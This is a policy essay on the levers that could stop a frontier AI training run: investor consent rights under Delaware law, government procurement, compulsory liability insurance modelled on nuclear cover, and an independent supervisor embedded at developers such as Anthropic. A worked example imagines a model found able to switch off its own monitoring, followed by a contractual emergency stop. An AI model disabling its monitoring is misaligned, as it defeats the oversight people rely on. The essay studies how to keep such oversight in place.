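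Anthropic has similar links between investment and compute. Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in the company after it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*. Google and Amazon, which also supply Anthropic's compute, receive non-voting shares under the structure in the prospectus, thezvi notes.

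None of the published conditions concerned the safety of a training run. Nvidia's plan and AMD's deal rewarded OpenAI for installing more chips, which is almost the opposite of restricting their use. Most of the full contracts are secret and may contain safety terms. But OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise their caution, and would have had good reason to announce any safety veto an investor held.

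### What Delaware law allows an investor to veto

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law would have to permit any investor veto over their training. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law gives a company's board the power to manage its business. Directors must use that power carefully and loyally, in the interests of the company and its stockholders. Because both developers are public benefit corporations, their directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them more room to accept a safety veto that might reduce profits.

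In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that a wide range of board decisions would need the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis. A stockholder sued almost ten years later. In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery held that several of these approval rights were void because they took too much power from the board. The decision threatened many investors' consent rights, and that July Delaware amended its corporation law to permit them.

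The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026. It held that the founder's rights were at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have put much the same terms in its charter. That meant a timely lawsuit might have cancelled them, but the stockholder had waited too long, so the court never decided whether the original terms were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

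The 2024 amendment that added section 122(18) to Delaware's General Corporation Law matters more for new contracts. It lets a company agree with a current or future stockholder to get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking specified actions. These can include stockholders and directors, and the wording seems broad enough to include an independent supervisor. OpenAI could therefore promise an investor not to start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP without the supervisor's approval. A lender with no shares could not use section 122(18), but could include a similar promise in an ordinary loan contract.

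The consent right must not contradict the company's charter or include anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A contract that let an investor choose those directors would probably conflict with the trust's power, but one that let the investor veto a training run probably would not.

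A later Chancery decision, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance* (June 2026), also favours investors. The court considered what the Moelis decision meant for other companies. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) reports the court's view that the Supreme Court had implicitly rejected the idea that boards have core powers that even a charter cannot limit. A weaker version of the rejected idea would have required anyone holding a right to limit those powers to take on directors' duties. If the court is right, a supervisor could hold a charter-based veto without owing stockholders all of a director's duties. But the court warned that the effects on disputes under section 141(a) would be hard to predict.

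Section 122(18) left directors' duties in place. Stockholders could still sue directors who had granted a veto for disloyal reasons, such as to help a competitor in which the directors owned shares. But once the company had made a valid agreement, its directors could not escape it just because they later thought the training run would be profitable. The company would have to comply or face the remedies in the contract.

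An investor that goes beyond a narrow veto takes on more legal risk, because consent rights can contribute to control of a company, and a controlling stockholder owes duties to the other stockholders. In *Basho Technologies* (2018), the Court of Chancery found that an investment fund had used such rights to block other financing until a software company accepted the fund's harsh terms. The court ordered the fund to pay about $20 million.

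Delaware narrowed its definition of a controlling stockholder in 2025. To qualify, an investor without a majority now generally needs at least a third of the votes, as well as power over management. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI would be too small if its votes matched its shares. A lender that has been running a borrower also takes a risk, because a court can move its claim behind those of other creditors if the borrower goes bankrupt. An investor or lender would be wise to leave the decision on each training run to the supervisor and stay out of hiring, budgets and product plans.

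Investors also have to ask for their veto at the right time. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) advises founders to design control before selling the first public share, which would also suit a safety-minded investor. It describes how Anthropic's first draft prospectus gave the founders no special vote, while a later draft added a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Public stockholders together have at most 49.9% of the votes on those matters, so they could not impose a training veto that the founders opposed.

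### Public money and the Anthropic dispute

Legislatures can use appropriations, the laws that allow agencies to spend money, to forbid particular kinds of purchase. Congress could, for example, bar agencies from buying AI services from any developer that trains above a threshold without a supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that legislatures fund defence programmes only if the programmes specify who can stop an AI system and which outside party checks that decision. A developer can still refuse government business and keep training, so such conditions work only if the developer values the contracts enough.

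Governments that own supercomputers have more direct control, since they can decide who uses the chips and for what, but they have far less compute than a frontier developer needs. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs comparable to H100s. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would take almost a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A public allocation could support useful safety research at a university, but OpenAI would not change its training plans to get one.

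In early 2026, the US government tried to use its position as a customer against Anthropic. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already in use in classified systems. The company supported lawful national-security work but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the dispute as being over who sets the boundary between lawful, safe use and strategically necessary use.

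Cancelling the contract would have been a weak threat, because even the full $200 million, if paid in 2026, would be about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The department instead threatened to use the Defense Production Act, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the military exclude a supplier from its contracts, and Congress intended it mainly for products that a foreign adversary might sabotage.

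The designation mattered most for its possible effect on other companies. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors that supply Anthropic with compute. If the department had been able to enforce Hegseth's statement literally, it could have cut Anthropic off from most of its chips without a law about training.

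Anthropic argued that the law applied only to the use of Claude in military contracts, and it sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate procurement law. Anthropic's suppliers kept working with it during the dispute, and in April it signed the agreement to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

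The dispute therefore shows little power to stop training, but it does show that officials will use procurement for their own ends, since the department was pressing a developer to remove restrictions. A law letting agencies refuse to buy from unsafe developers would need to define "unsafe" narrowly, or a future official could apply it to a company that had refused to help with surveillance.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, imagines how the pressure might have gone further. The author, who used to work on the technical side of a frontier developer, describes investors taking fright at a conflict with the government, so that the company can no longer raise money for the compute it has promised to buy. The government then guarantees its loans and compute contracts, and demands board seats and classified work in return. In the story, researchers leave and the company falls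 behind, so the government ends up controlling a developer that no longer matters.

Investors did not panic in 2026. But the story shows that public money would be most powerful when a developer cannot pay for its compute and private funders will not help. A government rescuing a company with $900 billion of commitments could insist on a certificate clause, and it might also become a stockholder. In June, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI developers, according to The Cairo Review, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chip-maker Intel. As a stockholder, the government could use section 122(18) to negotiate a consent right, but it would then profit from the training it was supposed to restrain.

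### Would investors want to slow a developer down?

A funder may have every power described here and still prefer a faster run. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves write that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. Anthropic's draft prospectus supports this claim, since the company said there that new models drive revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, as The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports. thezvi reads the prospectus's public version as a commitment to slow down only if the whole industry does.

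Investors tolerate some delay. Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and people familiar with the listing still expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. But Anthropic chose that delay and could end it at any time. Investors might value the company quite differently if an outsider could impose a delay of unknown length.

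Lenders have more reason than stockholders to want limits on AI training. thezvi reports that Anthropic's junior debt yields about 8.5%. A lender at that rate earns no more if the next model triples the company's value, but could lose its money if an accident bankrupts the company. A safety certificate is therefore a more natural condition for a loan than for a share purchase. This works only for accidents that people survive. As thezvi points out, shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so neither kind of investor has a financial incentive to prevent that.

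Rosenbacke and colleagues answer the objection by appealing to investors' duties. Pension funds and large asset managers look after other people's money, so once others have publicly named the risks of AI, a trustee who holds shares in a developer without pricing those risks can't later claim that nobody knew. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such funds to ask developers who has the power to stop a training run, publish which developers answer, and vote their shares accordingly.

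The argument is strongest for funds that invest across the whole economy. Suppose a pension fund has 2% of its money in AI developers and 98% in other companies. If an AI disaster cut the value of those other companies by 5%, the fund would lose 4.9% of its money, more than twice what it would lose if its AI shares became worthless. Such a fund should be willing to accept lower profits from AI for a smaller chance of disaster.

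The argument is weaker as a legal threat, because a trustee has to consider a risk but does not have to avoid it. Anthropic's prospectus contains 88 risk factors over 93 pages, so a trustee can show that it read the warnings and judged the price fair. If a fund refuses to invest, it gives up the profits, another investor buys the shares, and the training continues. Funds would have to act together to change this, and Anthropic's founders could still outvote them.

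The objection therefore fits how investors behave now. The duty argument gives them a reason to ask better questions but no power to hold developers to the answers. SoftBank's deal suggests that a large funder could get that power by asking for it before paying. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that such contracts would bind only willing developers, and they want legislation for the rest.

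## Insurers and compulsory cover

A lender loses money only if an accident ruins the developer. A liability insurer pays for the harm the developer does to other people, up to a limit, so it has a more direct reason to worry about a dangerous training run. Insurers also have experience changing how companies behave. The Institute for Law & AI lists their usual tools, which include covering only customers who meet safety standards, auditing customers, charging safer ones less and refusing to pay claims if a customer broke the policy's terms. But an insurer can use these tools to stop a training run only if the developer cannot train without insurance.

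### How an insurer could stop a run

A legislature could make insurance cover a condition of a training licence, a lender could require it in a loan covenant, or a cloud provider could ask for proof of it before giving access to chips. The insurer would then decide whether to provide cover, and the regulator, lender or cloud provider would act on that decision.

Suppose a law requires cover for the example run on 100,000 rented H100s. The developer first gives the insurer its training plan, security arrangements and test schedule, and the insurer's engineers inspect the site. The insurer may then refuse cover, or offer a policy that requires the developer to have a working shutdown system and let the engineers test a saved copy of the model every two weeks. The premium depends partly on what the engineers find. If the developer breaks a condition on day 50, the insurer suspends the policy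 and the developer can no longer train legally.

American nuclear insurance shows how quickly an insurer could withdraw cover. A specimen policy in the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) lets insurers inspect a reactor at any time and request the immediate correction of anything they believe is unduly dangerous. If the operator does not comply, insurers can stop the cover by notifying the operator and the federal regulator, with effect from midnight on the regulator's next business day. If a regulator received such a notice about the example run on a Friday, the cluster would do roughly another 10²⁵ FLOP before the cover stopped on Monday. With a 30-day notice period, it would do about 10²⁶ FLOP.

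If insurance is voluntary, a developer that is refused cover can train anyway. Suppose $1 billion of cover costs $80 million a year. A developer that is turned down saves the $80 million. Anthropic, for example, could pay a $1 billion claim from its own cash.

Big companies can also use a captive, an insurer they own that covers only them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the largest AI companies to do this if the law lets them. A captive would have little power to refuse cover, because the developer could replace its managers. Trout also notes that corporate customers practically insist on some kinds of liability insurance, so a developer without cover could lose sales. That gives insurers some influence over finished models, but an uninsured developer could still train the next one.

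Insurance also depends on liability, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. If victims cannot win in court, the insurer has nothing to pay and little reason to inspect the company.

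### Weil's and Trout's proposals

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would therefore start by changing liability. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses requiring insurance for training advanced AI as well as deploying it. According to Harvard (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil in February, the amount of insurance would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have to forecast those capabilities before training, though it could adjust the amount after testing saved copies of the model.

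Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover, and the worst would leave no one alive to sue. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident risked causing such a disaster, courts award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. If an AI system did $10 million of damage in a way that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, a court could add about $1 billion in punitive damages. Weil would put part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

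Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that this would work. Courts would have to guess the odds, suitable smaller accidents might be hard to find, and the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. A developer might also decide that hiring good lawyers is a more reliable investment than funding safety research.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) instead proposes copying much of the law on nuclear power. The developer alone would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. The cap would keep premiums affordable, and Trout doubts that raising it much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

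Trout wants the government to act as insurer of last resort for risks that private insurers cannot cover. Developers above a threshold of effective compute (FLOP adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would pay the government a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts and developers would estimate how likely each one is in a regular survey. Respondents would earn the most for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, a method Trout expects to encourage honesty. A developer that skipped the latest survey could not train a new frontier model.

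If the survey put the chance of a $1 trillion loss at 0.1%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion, more than the example run's $0.7 billion in rent. At 0.01% the fee would be $100 million, and at 1% it would be $10 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. A developer willing to pay the fee could still go ahead, so it is weaker than a veto.

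### The AI Underwriting Company's interest

The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Its plan combines a safety standard called AIUC-1, audits and liability cover for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its co-founder Rune Kvist compares the approach to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of carmakers. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC works with large insurers to cover companies that meet its standards. Most of these companies use AI agents, so the plan does not require anyone to get a training run approved.

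Trout, who now works for AIUC, has proposed a stronger scheme for frontier developers. A few of them would have to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also need a high financial rating and could not be a captive insurer.

AIUC could profit from such a law, which would increase demand for standards and audits. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, names Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors. Trout discloses the job in the paper and adds that AIUC did not fund the research. The scheme would also favour a new industry-wide insurer, which might leave AIUC with few policies to sell to frontier developers.

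After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail well above $500 million. A law requiring $2 billion of cover might therefore halt every frontier run, safe or dangerous, because nobody sold the insurance. Trout calls this a pyrrhic victory. To avoid it, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers did not.

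Both solutions weaken the veto. If the law forces insurers to offer cover, they cannot refuse a run outright, although they might still set conditions and suspend a policy. A mutual could refuse, but the developers who own it would be judging one another's runs. They might be lenient with everyone, or use the mutual to delay a competitor.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already has compulsory insurance of this kind. In the 1950s, utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover, which insurers would not provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made financial protection a condition of a reactor licence and limited the industry's liability for an accident. Insurers pooled their money to provide the cover, a representative of their pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), told the insurance broker WTW (2026). ANI is now the only pool that writes this insurance.

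The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the sums available after an accident at a large reactor:

- Private insurance pays the first $500 million for each site.
- The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether.
- A 5% surcharge on those contributions can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
- Congress decides whether to pay for anything beyond that, and the law does not say where the money would come from.

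Owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying their full contributions would take over six years. No accident has yet required these contributions. The most expensive American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million. But Japan's Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an American accident involving three reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the limit a subsidy. The Paris Convention, an international nuclear treaty, also has layers of cover, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from member states jointly.

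Price-Anderson sets the first layer of nuclear liability insurance at the most that private insurers offer "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms", a phrase quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance*. A similar rule for AI would avoid an accidental ban, because developers would not have to buy more cover than insurers sell. But if insurers offered only $50 million, developers would need only that much. According to Trout, the maximum offered by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has not grown substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

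Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) inspect plants throughout design, construction and operation, recommend improvements, and gather information for setting premiums, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. A poor engineering rating can add a surcharge. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A large reactor earns about that much in a day if its electricity sells for $45 per megawatt-hour, so the owner would worry far more about losing the insurance than about a surcharge.

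The industry's other insurer has more power over reactor owners. The regulator also requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site, and only a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides it. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, so an owner that left INPO would risk losing insurance it needs to operate. Trout reports that when INPO's warnings about one utility were ignored, INPO sent them to the board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives. According to InsuranceNewsNet, NEIL can also demand ten times a member's annual premium after heavy losses, so each owner has a reason to care how safely the others operate.

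There is good evidence that nuclear insurers can judge risk. ANI's ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), while a government report had estimated once every 20,000. A 1992 review of real incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, as Trout recounts.

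It is much harder to show that insurers made reactors safer, because the regulator, INPO and ANI all inspected the same plants, and the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Trout's evidence is mostly about pricing, inspections and advice, and includes no reactor that closed because an insurer suspended its cover. The precedent therefore supports using insurers as extra inspectors more than relying on them for a veto.

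### What a capped insurer stands to lose

Even a very good inspector may approve a dangerous run if it would pay for only a small part of the damage. Suppose a training run has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and the insurer's cover stops at $1 billion:

- Expected harm to everyone: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.
- Expected payment by the insurer: 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million.

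The insurer's incentive to refuse is a thousandth of what it would be if it paid for all the harm. The next table repeats the calculation with other limits. It includes $20 billion because Trout considers that to be about the most commercial cover a company can buy.

| Who pays | Most it could pay | Expected cost at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer with a $1 billion limit | $1 billion | $1 million |
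| Insurer under Trout's minimum | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Insurers at the commercial maximum | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Anthropic, from its cash and short-term investments | $131.7 billion | $132 million |
| Everyone affected | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

If Anthropic were fully liable, it would have far more to lose than its insurer. This undermines the usual argument for compulsory insurance, which is that a company too poor to pay for an accident has little reason to prevent it. When Trout wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether Anthropic could survive a $20 billion claim, but by mid-2026 it had more than $120 billion.

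Trout relies mainly on other reasons. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and competition for customers leads them to discount rare disasters. Insurers employ people to think about such events, and a premium makes a developer pay for the risk now. European insurers must also hold enough capital to survive a year of losses expected only once in 200 years. However, that rule alone would not force an insurer to prepare for a loss with a 0.1% chance each year, which would be expected once in 1,000 years.

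The premium can make refusal even less attractive. An insurer that charged $80 million for $1 billion of cover would expect to make money, before other costs, as long as the chance of paying in full was below 8%. It could profitably insure a run with a 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss, even though the expected harm would be $50 billion. A cautious insurer might still refuse, because one full payment would exceed twelve years of premiums.

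An insurer would focus more on smaller accidents. If its payout were capped at $1 billion, a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident would cost it $10 million on average, while a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would cost it $1 million. Its self-interest would still help if the same precautions prevented both, as Trout hopes, and better network security might well do so. But the insurer would have little financial reason to demand an expensive precaution that prevented only the largest disasters.

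### What insurers sold in 2025 and 2026

Insurers were trying to limit the AI cover they already provided while researchers were proposing to make such cover compulsory. Most business policies do not mention AI, but brokers generally expected them to pay for familiar problems such as false answers from a chatbot, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global.

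Other insurers saw a chance to sell new kinds of cover. AIUC arranges cover for AI agents, and the start-up Testudo entered the market hoping to benefit from being early. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools' mistakes.

The amounts insured are small compared with a frontier developer's risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. The month before, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated. Existing policies also almost always exclude war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, as Trout points out, so they leave most AI catastrophes uninsured.

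Some policies may pay claims arising from training. For example, professional liability insurance for technology companies sometimes covers copyright claims, which could matter if a developer trained on books without permission. But none of these policies requires an insurer to approve a training run, and no insurer appears to sell specific cover for a catastrophe that a model causes while still in training.

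### Missing data, shared failures and lax competition

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work Trout discusses, argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers would struggle to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers can model how an accident might happen, as they did for nuclear reactors, and require specific protections without knowing the exact odds. Insurers can also charge more for larger operations, which would discourage some growth.

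The reply is convincing for familiar hazards such as theft of the weights, but weaker for hazards that nobody has thought of. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI but concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI disasters are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and customers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. An insurer that cannot tell which training runs are dangerous could refuse to cover any of them or charge by size, but it could not refuse only the dangerous ones.

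Losses may also come all at once, because every copy of a model has the same weights and one flaw could harm thousands of customers on the same day. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that a limit on the largest possible loss is among the classic conditions for insurance. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital for all their business, so a single $1 trillion loss would use up almost all of it.

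Limits on each policy would protect the insurers. If five developers each had $2 billion of cover, the most insurers could pay in one disaster would be $10 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the government cover losses above the private layers and demand security measures in return. Insurers would then bear very little of the largest losses, so the government would have to do its own inspections or charge a fee like the one Trout proposes.

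Competition could make insurers less careful. Trout expects that if a law required only $100 million of cover and let many insurers provide it, they would underprice it to win customers, then wait to learn the real risk from accidents. A developer that one insurer refused could go to another. Trout proposes a single specialised insurer, like ANI, which would have no competitor to undercut it and could keep the benefits of its own safety research.

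A single insurer would still depend on developers for its income. If five developers each paid an 8% premium on $2 billion of cover, it would collect $800 million a year. Refusing one developer for a year would lose it $160 million, a fifth of that income. If the developer's training had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that used the full cover, refusing would save the insurer only $2 million in expected claims. An inspector would find it easier to refuse if their pay did not depend on the run going ahead.

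## An independent supervisor with a contractual power to stop

An insurer's inspector may hesitate to refuse a training run, because the insurer needs the premium. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, proposes that each frontier developer give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

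Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

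### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details, after an internal review, when they really matter. METR's other researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

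Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices, though it can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

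Before these terms were agreed, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report cited by NDTV. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. By mid-October, OpenAI had only promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, although METR and Redwood had already looked inside its systems for their pilot review. In December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, because protecting intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying.

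Even with these gaps, METR probably knows far more about Anthropic's training than any regulator does. It can warn the public about a dangerous run, but Anthropic has not said that METR can delay one.

### Whether any outsider can stop a run

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that, as far as they could see, no frontier developer had described an outsider who could stop anything. No published arrangement had changed that by early December. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described new limits that Anthropic had placed on itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is postponing its next pretraining run and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic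 can therefore end them when it likes.

OpenAI has come closer to giving someone else the power to stop it, but only for releases. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments about the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. This power is real, and state officials have a reason to notice if OpenAI ignores it. But the committee is hardly an outsider, since it belongs to the company's parent, and the attorneys general described a power to halt releases, not training.

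Amodei would like legislation to go further. Diario TI reports that under his proposal, regulators could block training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. Critics question how much Anthropic wants this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists Nathan Calvin's objection that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model.

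### From evaluator to supervisor

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to give the embedded team a common source of funding and the authority to halt certain actions, both of which Anthropic's evaluators lack. They call the result a supervisor. All participating developers would pay into a pooled fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the teams. The person with the authority to halt those actions would not report to the developer's chief executive, who could not dismiss them.

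Developers could easily afford the supervision. If each supervisory team had 20 people and cost $20 million a year, it would cost about as much as renting the example cluster of 100,000 H100s for four days. Keeping the fund independent is harder. The paper's outline for the independent body would limit each contributor to 20% of its funding. Five developers paying equal shares could just meet that limit, but if one left, the other four could supply at most 80% of the budget. Investment funds, which the paper also proposes as contributors, would then have to pay more, or the teams would shrink whenever a developer quarrelled with its supervisor and withdrew. Under the outline, the body would receive two years of funding in advance, which would at least give it time to replace the lost money.

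A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board and finally to the independent body. Each step would have a time limit, though the paper doesn't say how long. If the limits were one, two and three days, the example cluster would do about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in those six days, roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. That delay might be acceptable for a concern about the next model's abilities, but it would be too long if agents were attacking another company.

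At the end of this path, the supervisor could forbid three kinds of action, all announced publicly beforehand:

- the start of any training run that would exceed an agreed amount of compute;
- the release of a model whose capabilities pass an agreed level;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment.

The first item covers only the start of a run. If a test on day 40 showed that the half-trained model was dangerous, the developer could argue that the supervisor had lost its chance to stop the run. A contract should also cover continuing a run, and should count linked runs together, which would require an audited compute ledger.

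The supervisor also needs a working technical means of stopping jobs. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds, but OpenAI operates it. The supervisor could have its own login that can stop jobs but not start them, and could test it monthly by stopping a small experiment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want an independent observer at such a test.

### The rules for a stop

The paper lists the rules that a contract needs and leaves most of the numbers to later negotiation. Suppose that on day 40 of the example run, the supervisor finds evidence that the model can switch off its own monitoring. With some invented time limits, the contract might work like this:

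1. On day 40, the supervisor orders an emergency stop of 72 hours and records the evidence.
2. On day 43, the independent body either lets the stop lapse or extends it by 14 days. Only this body can grant an extension.
3. By day 50, a separate panel with technical advisers decides the developer's appeal.
4. On day 57, training resumes unless the supervisor has presented new evidence.

The first three days would cost $14 million in idle chips and the full 17 days about $82 million. The evidence needed should rise with the cost. A strong suspicion might be enough for the first three days, because a mistake would do limited damage, while an extension would require results that the panel's advisers could reproduce. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that no rule removes the underlying difficulty, because a standard of evidence high enough to avoid interrupting safe work would also let danger through.

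Anyone who overrides a stop would have to give a name and a reason, and the independent body would publish both. The contract must also say who may override, because the stop binds the developer only if that power belongs to the independent body alone. If the developer's board can override a stop, the supervisor can embarrass the company but has no veto. The supervisor's decisions *not* to act would also be recorded, so that someone can later ask why it ignored a warning. Fixed terms and a waiting period before supervisors could work for the developer would make it harder to sway them with job offers.

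The proposal gives the independent body two roles that don't fit together well. In one part of the paper, it runs the fund and extends emergency stops. In the outline at the end, it only judges whether developers have answered questions about who controls their systems, and is explicitly not a regulator or an evaluator of models. Its five to seven members would come from fields such as public health, law and investment. They could run a fund, but they would need a technical staff to rule on a model that disables its monitoring.

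A developer that signed alone would risk falling behind competitors that hadn't. Under the proposal, the stops would therefore take effect only when a set number of developers have signed, as is often the case with treaties. If five developers are at the frontier and the contract requires four, the first three can sign without slowing down. The fifth, if it stays out, could still race ahead later. The contract must also deal with a signatory that leaves. If the others are then free to leave as well, one departure could end the scheme, but if they remain bound, the developer that left could overtake them.

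### Making a developer obey

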